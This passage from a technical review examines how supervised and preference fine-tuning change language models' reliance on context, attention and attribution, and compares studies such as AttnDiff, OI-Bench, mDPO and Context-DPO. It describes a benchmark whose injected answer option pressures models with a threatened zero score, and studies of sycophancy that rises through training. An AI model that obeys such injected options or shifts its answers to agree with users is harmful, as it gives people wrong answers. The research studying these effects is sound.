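where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to $s$ while the model writes its response, and $\theta_h$ is the coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they hid each token of the context with probability one half and recorded how probable the model's original response remained. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the results. On new examples, the scores predicted the effect of hiding text about as well as methods that must hide text many times for every example. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly.

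Attention weights carry information about what an output depends on, but some heads carry much more of it than others. A before-and-after comparison that averages over all heads can miss a change in the informative ones, or show a large change that comes from heads that hardly matter. The coefficients are also specific to one model. Tuning could change what a head does with the tokens it attends to without changing its attention, so the coefficient $\theta_h$ would change while the attention $a_h$ stayed the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted coefficients only for models that were already fine-tuned. Fitting them on checkpoints before and after DPO would show whether the model had come to rely on different heads.

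### A measure on which preference tuning changes almost nothing

Developers of open models want to know when someone has released an altered copy of their work. In *ATTNDIFF*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify such copies by their attention. Fine-tuning is a common way to alter a copy, so they tested the method on models trained with PPO and DPO.

The method uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a sentence stating that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each prompt, every head produces a table of attention weights, with a row for each position and a column for each token that the position can attend to. Subtracting one table from the other gives $\Delta A$, the change in that head's attention when the word changes. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta A$ into simple patterns, whose sizes are the singular values. Zhang and colleagues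 keep the three largest singular values for each head. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of prompts yields 3,072 numbers, which form one row of a matrix $F$.

Two models may have different numbers of heads, so the method doesn't match heads directly. It computes $K = FF^\top$, a 60-by-60 matrix that records how closely the effect of each prompt pair resembles the effect of every other pair. After centring, which removes the averages, the similarity score for two models is their centred kernel alignment (CKA):

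$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar K' \rangle}{\|\bar K\|\,\|\bar K'\|}.$$

Here $\bar K$ and $\bar K'$ are the centred matrices of the two models, $\langle \bar K, \bar K' \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\|\bar K\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors. It equals 1 when the matrices are identical apart from an overall scale.

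The two PPO derivatives of Llama-2-7B both scored 1.0000 against the original, and the two DPO derivatives scored 0.9992 and 0.9994. The table shows some of these scores alongside two other comparisons with Llama-2-7B. One applies the same procedure to ordinary attention tables, without the subtraction. The other measures how well a linear combination of the original model's output scores reproduces the derivative's. Dashes mark comparisons with no listed result.

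| Model | AttnDiff | Ordinary attention tables | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B PPO (policy) | 1.0000 | – | 0.9891 |
| Tülu 2 DPO | 0.9992 | – | 0.6735 |
| Llama-2-7B DPO | 0.9994 | – | 0.7144 |
| Vicuna 1.5 (SFT) | 0.9986 | 0.9944 | 0.9999 |
| Code Llama | 0.9890 | 0.5134 | 0.7833 |
| Llemma | 0.9856 | 0.2902 | 0.6367 |
| Llama 3 8B (unrelated) | 0.2299 | 0.4751 | – |

The attention measure can miss large changes in attention, so the DPO rows support the reweighting view less than they seem to. In those rows, the outputs changed a great deal while the measure barely changed. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama-2-7B, still scores 0.9856 after about 700 billion tokens of further training, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Yet its attention to a given text had changed greatly, since on ordinary attention tables it resembles Llama-2-7B less than the unrelated Llama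 3 8B does. The measure subtracts whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common, and this evidently removed most of Llemma's change.

Zhang and colleagues ran the version without subtraction on 11 derivative models, none of them trained on preferences. Vicuna, an SFT chat model, scored 0.9944, so DPO models might well score highly too.

This insensitivity is deliberate, because a fingerprint is useful only if it survives alteration. A version of Llama-2-7B cut down to 1.3 billion weights still scored 0.9879. But the singular values also discard the information that matters here, which is which tokens a head attends to. For example, if changing "never" to "always" makes a head move 0.3 of its attention at the last position from "lines" to "parallel", with no other effect, the only non-zero singular value is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.42. If tuning makes the head move the same amount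 from "geometry" to "intersect" instead, the value is still 0.42 and the fingerprint is identical.

CKA is also insensitive to some differences. Doubling every change in attention would leave the score at 1, and because CKA is a cosine, scores close to 1 make differences look smaller than they are. At a score of 0.9992, the two matrices differ by about 4% after the best rescaling. For Llemma, Zhang and colleagues report a difference of 17.7%.

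The PPO models are a weak test because they may barely differ from the original. One of the rival fingerprints uses 50 queries with trigger phrases, optimised to make the original model give set responses. Both PPO models gave the set response every time, while the DPO models did so in 4% and 28% of cases. One PPO model also has "reward" in its name, so it may be a reward model rather than a chat model. However, the PPO models score lower on a hidden-state measure of similarity to the original (0.62 and 0.75) than the DPO models do (0.93 and 0.95), which is hard to reconcile with how little the PPO models' outputs changed.

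The comparison for the DPO models is between the base model and the final one, with no SFT checkpoint in between, so SFT may account for part of the fall in the output measure. This confound affects the attention result less. Attention changed little overall, so neither stage can have changed it much unless their effects cancelled out.

These scores are evidence against a wholesale reorganisation of attention, which would presumably have lowered the DPO models' scores towards the 0.23 or less of unrelated models. But they could easily miss changes in a few heads, or in which tokens those heads attend to. A DPO-trained derivative of another model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored a little lower, at 0.9814, so not every DPO model scores above 0.999.

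### Less attention to an option the training penalised

In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a fifth option to four-option multiple-choice questions. This option urges the model to choose it, for example by threatening a score of zero for any other choice, and doesn't answer the question. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, to resist such options and examined how much each attention head drew from the added option before and after training.

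The preference data closely matched this aim. Liou and colleagues collected model responses to questions with an added option and labelled those that rejected or ignored the option as better than those that followed it or wavered. They sampled about 7,300 responses of each kind. For PPO, a judge model scored responses from 0 (followed the added option) to 3 (explicitly rejected it). Both runs froze the original weights and trained small add-on matrices in the attention layers and MLPs.

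After tuning, as intended, adding the option turned a correct answer into a wrong one less often, though the change was modest. On questions held out from training, this rate fell from 18.3% to 15.4% after DPO and to 14.3% after PPO. On a separate test of choosing software tools, it fell from 13.0% to 8.7% after DPO and to 4.7% after PPO.

The attention analysis measured the size of each head's contribution from the added option at the last position before the answer, then subtracted the average for the four original options. This measure seems closer to the product of weight and vector size that Kobayashi and colleagues used than to the attention weight alone. Before training, several heads in the deep layers drew much more from the added option than from the others. Both DPO and PPO reduced this excess across most deep heads. After DPO, the remaining excess was concentrated in a smaller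 set of heads, while PPO reduced it more evenly and kept its original pattern across heads. Contributions from the four original options also changed, so training did more than reduce the contribution from the added one.

This is better evidence than the AttnDiff scores that preference fine-tuning can change how much particular tokens contribute. The models compared before and after training share a starting checkpoint, so an earlier SFT stage can't explain the difference. The added option's contribution may be inflated because it is often much longer than a genuine answer such as "−7", but this applies equally before and after training.

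Liou and colleagues present the attention results only as heat maps and don't report the average drop or how much it varied across questions. They didn't run plain SFT on the preferred responses, so their results don't rule out that training on good answers alone would have the same effect. The difference between DPO and PPO is also hard to interpret because the two runs used different training signals, learning rates and add-on matrix sizes.

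It's also unclear whether the reduced attention caused the better answers. The model may already have classified the added option as a trick in earlier layers and at earlier tokens, and the deep heads may attend less to it at the last position before the answer as a result. Blocking those heads from attending to the option in the original model (attention knockout) would help distinguish the two possibilities.

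The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues pooled every head over 60 general sentences, while Liou and colleagues examined the tokens that their preference labels were about. The log-odds formula for an ideally trained model also gives a reason to expect different results, since a piece of context gains or loses influence only if the reward gap between two answers depends on it. In Liou and colleagues' study, the reward depended directly on how the model treated the added option. The Llama-2-7B derivatives presumably had no comparable training on the one-word changes in the fingerprinting prompts.

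### What supervised fine-tuning does to attention

SFT can shift attention too, and the direction depends on the training examples. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same SFT objective, once on examples with relevant passages and once on examples without them. They then gave both models questions with a supporting passage and checked which part of the input received the most attention for each token of the answer. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with passages, but for only 23.6% in the other model. In that second model, the model's own earlier output received the most attention for 51.1% of tokens.

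Behaviour changed along with attention. When given a passage, the model trained with passages averaged 61.5% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 57.7% for the other model. The gap was wider, at 72.3% to 60.7%, on a dataset whose passages contradict what the model has learned. Without a passage, the model trained with passages did worse than the other model. Adding a passage also changed its hidden states more. Their average cosine similarity with and without the passage was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the other model.

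Counting only the most-attended part can exaggerate a difference. If the passage's share of attention rises from 0.33 to 0.35 and the share of the model's own output falls from 0.35 to 0.33, the most-attended part changes even though little attention has moved. Lee and colleagues also compare the two tuned models only with each other, not with the base model, so we can't tell from the figures whether one kind of training raised attention to the passage or the other lowered it. The two runs shared an objective and a starting point, so the difference likely comes from the training examples, and a rise in attention to the context is not characteristic of preference fine-tuning itself.

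*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares one model, Mistral-7B, before and after SFT. The preferences are ones a user states in conversation, such as a dislike of jazz mentioned before asking what to do in New Orleans. The original model often stopped following them after a few turns of unrelated conversation. The researchers then trained it on responses it had written when a prompt reminded it of the preference. On new topics, the tuned model followed preferences without a reminder, and did so better than the original model did with any of the prompting or retrieval methods they tried.

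Attention to the stated preference rose by up to 4.97%, and typically by less, while behaviour changed markedly. The model had written the training responses itself, so SFT mostly taught it to do without a reminder what it could already do with one. Its attention still changed, which shows that fine-tuning can make an existing behaviour more common and also change what a model attends to.

A third SFT study found a shift away from the user's text. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and tested whether models could retrieve it. Most of the eight instruct models made more errors than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template, the markers that label text as coming from the user or the assistant. Removing the template reduced errors, sometimes below the base model's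 level. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

In one middle-layer head of each model, chosen because it attended most to the user's text, adding the template moved some attention from that text to the assistant's part of the conversation. This happened in every model, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that retrieved the sentence perfectly at the lengths tested, so the shift did not always cause errors.

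To test whether the shift affected performance, Wang and colleagues picked one such head in every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and scaled down its attention to everything except the user's text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, retrieval accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the drop caused by the template. On questions that also require arithmetic or sorting, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 45.8%. Attention therefore explains at most part of the loss, especially since they chose the scaling strength using the same retrieval test.

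Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to SFT examples that a model can answer from memory, which do little to train it to use the user's text. This is plausible, but the official Llama 2 chat models also went through RLHF, so preference fine-tuning may have contributed to the effect. The attention analysis compares two prompt formats in one tuned model, not different checkpoints.

The result complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues gave their models text without a chat template, the format in which tuned models' retrieval came closest to that of base models or exceeded it. The tuned models might have scored lower with the template. But a base model has had little or no training on the template's markers, so using it for both would disadvantage the base model. An SFT checkpoint and its DPO successor normally share a template, which is another reason to prefer that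 comparison.

### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads matter more than others for using information from a passage. Wu and colleagues identified "retrieval heads" that copy information from the context, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw on their findings. Preference fine-tuning could weaken these heads, shift the copying to other heads, or leave them intact but change when they copy.

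The template experiment gives some indirect support to the last possibility, at least for instruct models in general. Models that missed the hidden sentence with the template could often retrieve it without the template, so their weights still supported copying. But the recovered ability might use different heads from the ones the base model used. One could test this by scoring every head in the base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints by how often it attends to the token the model is copying, and checking whether the same heads score highest in all three. Removing the top heads from each checkpoint would show whether retrieval still depends on them.

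## Tests that alter or remove the context

The most direct way to measure context reliance is to change the context and check whether the answer changes with it. This requires no access to attention weights or activations, so it works on models whose weights are private. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) give models a passage in which an earthquake destroys Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. They then ask for the capital of Afghanistan and check whether the model answers Herat, from the passage, or Kabul, from memory. Asking the same questions before and after tuning shows whether tuning changed how often the model answers from the context.

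Replacing a name in the passage is a cleaner test than deleting the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which adding a passage before the question, even an irrelevant one, led six models to abandon a learned answer in over 60% of cases. A change in the answer after adding or deleting a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage's content.

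The prompt also affects how often models follow the context. Jeripity Venkata placed a false one-sentence statement before a question, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. The rate fell to 84.0% when the model had already given its own answer in the conversation. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the statement between 6% and 71% of the time. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need identical prompts, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

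Relying more on context isn't always better. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and supplied a passage as a distraction. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's belief and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted that belief.

Researchers can also remove the context from the training data. If a model trained without the context behaves like one trained with it, the training probably made little use of the context.

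### Preference training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 10,000 preference pairs. Each pair consisted of an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They trained the model once on the full data and once with every image deleted. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers about images from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO had taught the model "unconditional" preferences, which ignore the image.

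The result is weaker than it seems, because DPO with images had only raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28, leaving little improvement for the deletion to undo. It does show that the images contributed almost nothing to the gain from this training run.

The DPO loss permits this because each pair of answers appears with only one image. Suppose the better answers tend to be more careful or more detailed. The model can then raise their probability by favouring careful, detailed text whatever the image contains. To write this out, let $m$ be the image, $q$ the question and

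$$h(m,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}.$$

The standard loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(h(m,y_w) - h(m,y_l)\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, adding 5 to the log-probability of $y_w$ lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss is the same whether the model adds 5 for every image or only for the image that supports the answer. If the model adds 5 for every image, the reward gap is the same for all images, so by the log-odds criterion the image has gained no influence.

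mDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a term that compares two images for the same answer:

$$-\log \sigma\big(h(m_w,y_w) - h(m_l,y_w)\big).$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a random crop of less than 20% of it, which leaves too little information to support the answer. If the model adds 5 points for every image, the two values of $h$ cancel and this term stays at 0.69. It falls to 0.47 if the model adds the 5 points only for the full image.

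This term doesn't follow from the derivation of DPO, where the normalising factor $Z$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. Two different images have different factors, which don't cancel. The term is better understood as a direct penalty on ignoring the image. The model could also reduce the penalty by learning to recognise cropped images, without checking the answer against the image.

A second addition is the anchor term, $-\log \sigma\big(h(m_w,y_w)\big)$. Standard DPO depends only on the gap between two answers, so it can make both less probable as long as the worse one falls further. The anchor counteracts this by penalising any fall in the better answer's probability relative to the reference model.

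| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench responses with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with the image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both additions) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helps more than the anchor, and using both raises the MMHalBench score by more than the sum of their separate gains. The most relevant evidence on context reliance comes from questions with a false premise about the image, where following the text leads to one answer and looking at the image leads to another. On these questions, the untuned model scored 0.83, the DPO model 1.50 and the mDPO model 4.17. The test images are not cropped, so the gain can't come from learning to recognise crops. But MMHalBench has only 96 questions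 of eight types, so only about a dozen have a false premise.

The model may hallucinate less partly because it mentions fewer objects. On another benchmark, AMBER, it mentioned 74.1% of an image's objects with DPO but 67.4% with mDPO.

### Choosing which part of the image to hide

A random crop removes both relevant and irrelevant parts of an image. In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the relevant part. They make 30 copies of each image, mask a random 9% of each copy, and use CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors, to compare the copies with the original. They use the copy least similar to the original as the rejected image, assuming that its mask covers something important.

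They also split the model's preference between two answers into the log-odds of the better answer over the worse when the model sees only the question, and the amount the image adds. A model can order nearly every training pair correctly using the text-only part, while the image's part stays near zero or hardly varies between images. In the open model LLaVA, the internal representations of 200 original and masked images largely overlapped when plotted, both before and after ordinary DPO. The overlap gives no sign that DPO made the model more sensitive to the missing content, but this evidence is only suggestive because a small difference between two representations can still change an answer.

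The final version of PEA-DPO drops the reference model and stops training on a pair once its gap reaches a target size. It raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 from 2.11 to 3.02 on MMHalBench and cut the share of Object HalBench responses that mention an absent object from 53.6% to 4.3%. The same model trained with mDPO scored 2.39 and 35.7%, but the two methods used different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image term.

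The ablation's labels are slightly ambiguous, but on the usual reading, the score was 2.81 with only the comparison between answers and 2.44 with only the comparison between images. If so, most of the improvement came from ordinary preference training on better data or with a better loss. The choice of rejected image also mattered, since rotating the image instead of masking it gave only 2.47, lower than leaving out the image comparison altogether.

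Ordinary DPO can outperform mDPO when the data are suitable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the same LLaVA model on RLHF-V, a dataset of more than 5,000 pairs with human feedback on individual segments of a response. DPO lowered the MMHalBench hallucination rate from 51.0% to 37.5%, while mDPO lowered it only to 49.8%. Averaged over five benchmarks, DPO improved on the untuned model by 21% and mDPO by 0.2%. DPO also did better than mDPO on two Qwen models, but by a smaller margin.

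The data may explain this. If two answers differ mainly in a claim about the picture, the model can't rely much on style and has to use the picture to tell which answer is better. Li and colleagues were testing their own method and used different settings for DPO and mDPO, so other explanations remain possible.

### Reward models that make little use of the prompt

In text-only training, the prompt takes the place of the image. RLHF can have the same problem because the reward model may learn to score responses with little regard to the question. Mathematics experiments by Xu and colleagues show that this can happen, since deleting the question barely affected which solutions the reward models chose. Deletion also had little effect on reward models that score each step of a solution separately.

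Ordinary preference pairs may give a reward model little reason to check whether a response fits its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt from the response. Choosing the response whose prompt is easier to recover identifies the preferred one with an accuracy near 50%, which is chance, however much data the decoder was trained on. Apparently, both responses in a pair tend to be on topic. The prompt may still determine which one is better, because a wrong solution to an equation reveals the equation as clearly as a right one does.

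Reward models do use the prompt, however. *Poolwise* (2026) pairs each response with its original prompt and with several others. The original prompt received the highest score in 94% to 97% of the reported comparisons. When a fixed reply replaced the real response, the original prompt beat randomly chosen ones no more often than chance, so the scores depended on the match between prompt and response.

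This is weaker evidence about training than it appears. A reward model could deduct ten points from every response that doesn't match its prompt and rank the matching ones by style. It would do very well in these comparisons, but tuning a language model on its scores would not make the language model use the details of a prompt more than before.

### Why context reliance can rise and then fall

Training data can also reduce context reliance when every example includes a relevant context. Goyal and colleagues observed this in supervised fine-tuning when they trained three base models (Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets and tested them every 50 steps with passages that contradict known facts. When they trained Llama-2-7B on the Tülu dataset, the share of answers that followed these passages rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually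 declined. Average performance on standard benchmarks improved throughout. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and datasets.

The same pattern appeared outside question answering. In one task, the prompt asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to follow the instruction instead of completing the proverb with "fonder". Accuracy on tasks of this kind rose from 40% to 70%, then fell.

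Goyal and colleagues tested several simple explanations:

- The model might have memorised facts that contradict the test passages. About 5% of the Alpaca dataset mentions countries or their capitals, but removing those examples didn't prevent the fall on questions about capitals.
- The model might have overfitted to the training data. But the peak often came well before the end of the first pass over the data, while the benchmarks were still improving.
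- The data might have contained too few examples with a context. Training on only the 30% of Alpaca examples that include one still produced a fall, as did training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer.

Telling the model to answer only from the context didn't prevent the fall either. In the chat-template study, Wang and colleagues also found that few examples in instruction datasets depend on the user's text, but the SQuAD result shows that adding more examples with passages isn't enough.

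The important difference between training examples is whether the model needs the context to answer. It can say from memory which country Lionel Messi plays for, even if the prompt includes a passage about his career, but it has to read a table of scores to rank the players in it. To separate the two kinds of example, Goyal and colleagues deleted the context and measured how well the model predicted each answer. They then removed the 25% of examples whose answers were easiest to predict. Context reliance barely fell when the model was fine-tuned on the rest of Alpaca's context examples, and it didn't fall with the rest of SQuAD.

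They explain the timing with a simplified transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input consists of a context token, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Each training example shifts the head's attention towards whichever token better predicts the answer, and shifts it more when the model's error is larger. At first, the examples that need the context have the largest errors, so attention moves towards the context. Once the model answers those well, the examples it can answer from memory have the larger errors. In these, the subject predicts the answer better than the context, so attention moves back towards the subject.

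Goyal and colleagues prove that, for some learning rate, this reversal occurs over the first two training steps if at least half of the examples need the context. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it causes the effect in a real model. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during training, but they make no causal claim about this because information from the context can reach the answer through other positions.

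They also tried updating only the query and key matrices, which determine where an attention head reads from. This left the value matrices and MLPs unable to store new facts. Context reliance improved on questions like the one about Herat, but not on altered biographies or proverbs, and performance on standard benchmarks was lower. The mixed result is hard to interpret. In the simplified model, changes to the query and key matrices cause the fall in context reliance, so freezing everything else shouldn't prevent it. But the improvement suggests newly stored facts contribute to the fall in some tasks.

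Adding examples with false passages helped only on similar tasks. When the added data was 10% the size of Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the proverbs, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on context-dependent data made it more faithful to its context but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter responses explained only part of that drop.

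These experiments test only SFT. A similar sequence could occur in DPO, whose loss also gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly.

### Preference pairs that reward following the passage

Context-DPO, the method behind the Bobby Moore example, trains on pairs in which the preferred answer appears only in the passage. Bi and colleagues built their benchmark, ConFiQA, from 30,295 facts about 5,042 well-known entities, so models would probably know the true answers. GPT-4 wrote a passage around each true fact, and the researchers then replaced the relevant name with another of the same type. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions: single facts, chains of two to four facts with one replaced, and chains with every fact replaced. Each answer in a training pair includes the reasoning that leads to it.

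The table shows how often models gave the passage's answer when every fact in a chain was replaced. The prompt in the third column presents the passage as someone's opinion and instructs the model to answer accordingly.

| Model | Before | With a special prompt | After SFT on the preferred answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 38.8% | 50.7% | 39.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 21.7% | 13.0% | 23.5% | 48.9% |
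| Mistral-7B-instruct | 14.1% | 26.7% | 13.8% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-instruct | 10.0% | 31.0% | 11.5% | 54.9% |

The effect also appeared on other data. On altered passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, Qwen2's rate rose from 54.8% to 92.5%. In another test, where the prompt gave one worked example and new facts to use in answering questions, Qwen2's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.4%.

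For Llama-2, the special prompt did almost as well as DPO on the hardest questions, so the original weights could already produce most of the behaviour. For the other three models, DPO did much better than the prompt.

Some of the increase may come from the form of the answers. A response that gives both the passage's claim and the true answer gets no credit. On single-fact questions, the share of Llama-2's responses consisting of exactly the passage's answer rose from 0.5% to 64.7%. Training made its answers terser, which would have raised the main score even if the model used the passage no more than before.

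The preferred answer is also false in every training pair. The model needs the passage to find the particular false name, but it could also learn to suppress true answers it has memorized. Bi and colleagues checked whether tuning reduced factual accuracy with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions that supplies no passage. Scores changed little, from 42.8% to 43.0% on one measure for Qwen2 and from 54.7% to 52.7% for Mistral. This is evidence against a general preference for falsehoods. A closer check would be to ask the tuned models the ConFiQA questions without a passage, and again with an accurate one.

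Bi and colleagues say SFT failed because it does not compare better answers with worse ones. Goyal and colleagues' results make that explanation less convincing, since SFT on ordinary instruction data initially more than doubled how often the Llama-2-7B base model followed passages, before the rate declined.

In both SFT and DPO, the direction of the change depends on whether the training data require the context. Bunny could fit its preference pairs without the image, and Llama-2 could answer many of its SFT examples from memory. In the Context-DPO pairs, only the context could supply the preferred answer.

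### Adding the user's opinion

A user's stated opinion is part of the context, but it often should not affect the answer. Researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, by adding an opinion to the prompt and checking whether the answer shifts towards it. Preference fine-tuning is a plausible cause of sycophancy, because people may prefer responses that agree with them.

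*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests checkpoints from three open model families on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Sycophancy rose from the base model to the final model in every family, but preference fine-tuning caused only a minor part of the increase. In SmolLM3, most of the increase came from an extra stage between pretraining and SFT, and a method related to DPO then left the rate unchanged. In Tülu 3, most of the increase came from SFT, and DPO added 7.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, SFT added 8.0 points, DPO added 2.2, and the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, added 11.7.

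Different kinds of sycophancy change differently during training. The study also measures how often agreeing with the user leads a model to a wrong answer. That rate was already high in the base models and fell after SFT in all three model families.

Pretrained models may already be sensitive to pressure in a prompt because of what they attend to. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) adds increasingly forceful appeals to authority to a prompt while keeping its factual content fixed. As the pressure rose, pretrained models' attention shifted from the factual tokens to the authority tokens. RLHF can correct this only if the reward model scores the correct answer higher than the sycophantic one. If the scores are similar, the training signal is close to zero, and if the reward model favours agreement, training makes the problem worse.

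The choice of preference pairs can also change sycophancy indirectly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the SFT checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. In the official release, sycophancy was slightly lower after DPO than at this checkpoint. (The 7.2-point rise in the other study comes from a different test.) The researchers kept the prompts of the official DPO dataset but replaced the responses. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote every preferred response, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response. DPO on these pairs more than doubled sycophancy.

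The proposed explanation is that the larger model is more sycophantic than the smaller one, and that DPO moves the tuned model towards the larger model's habits in general, including habits that the training prompts don't elicit. The official dataset doesn't record which model wrote each response, so the researchers couldn't check whether its preferred responses came from less sycophantic models. If the explanation is right, training on preference pairs can change how a model responds to a user's opinion even when the prompts contain no opinions. Inspecting the pairs would not reveal this change, so detecting it would require testing the tuned model on prompts that contain opinions.

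## Attribution: which tokens and internal connections the output depends on

Replacing a name or deleting an image shows how much an answer depends on that one piece of context. Ranking several hundred tokens this way would mean altering each one and rerunning the model every time. Attribution methods estimate all of these effects together, usually from gradients. They can also score the connections between layers, which makes them one of the few tools for studying both which tokens an answer depends on and the route through the layers by which those tokens affect it.

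### Scoring the tokens of a prompt

The simplest score for a token multiplies each number in its vector by the output's gradient with respect to that number and adds up the products. This fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the score for $x$ is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

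Their remedy is integrated gradients. It needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as all-zero vectors for text. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the output to explain, $x_i$ is one number in the input, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

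Completeness links these scores to the log-odds criterion for an ideally trained model. Let $F$ be the log-odds of answer A over answer B, and let the baseline be the same prompt with the passage's vectors set to zero. The passage's scores then add up to its effect on the log-odds. In the earlier example with two kinds of training, that total would stay at 1.39 after a bonus that ignores the passage and rise to 4.39 after one that depends on it. (Zeroed vectors only approximate a missing passage, since the model never saw such vectors in training.)

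How the credit is divided among individual tokens is less certain than the total. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Similar cases arise in language models whenever an answer needs both a fact in the passage and a word in the question.

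Integrated gradients also gives identical scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every input. If tuning moved a computation from one set of attention heads to another without changing the model's outputs, the scores would not change.

### Instruction words after supervised fine-tuning

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the simpler gradient method in an early before-and-after comparison, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*. They compared the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with Vicuna, the chat model made from it with SFT. They multiplied each prompt token's vector by the gradient to estimate how much the probability of each response token would fall if that prompt token were missing.

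They then rescaled the scores for each response token so that the most important prompt token got 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. If $S_n$ lists the remaining scores of prompt token $n$ across the response, its importance density is

$$a_n = \frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\big(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\big)^{1/4}}.$$

A token that scores 10 for one response token has a density of 1, and a token that scores 10 for each of 16 response tokens has a density of 8. The measure is therefore high for words that influence the response throughout. After a further normalisation, the average density of the instruction words was higher in Vicuna on all three sets of prompts (1.13 against 0.94, 1.56 against 1.27, and 1.34 against 1.18).

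Wu and colleagues conclude that this training makes the response depend more consistently on the instruction. But each model was scored on its own responses, so the difference may come partly from the text. Vicuna's responses had densities of 1.23, 1.62 and 1.46 when they followed the instruction and 0.89, 1.28 and 0.93 when they didn't, even though its weights were the same. These gaps are larger than the ones between the two models, so Vicuna could have scored higher just because more of its responses followed the instruction. Scoring both models on the same responses would separate the two explanations. The study didn't test RLHF, so its evidence is only about SFT.

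### Emotional language in summaries after PPO and DPO

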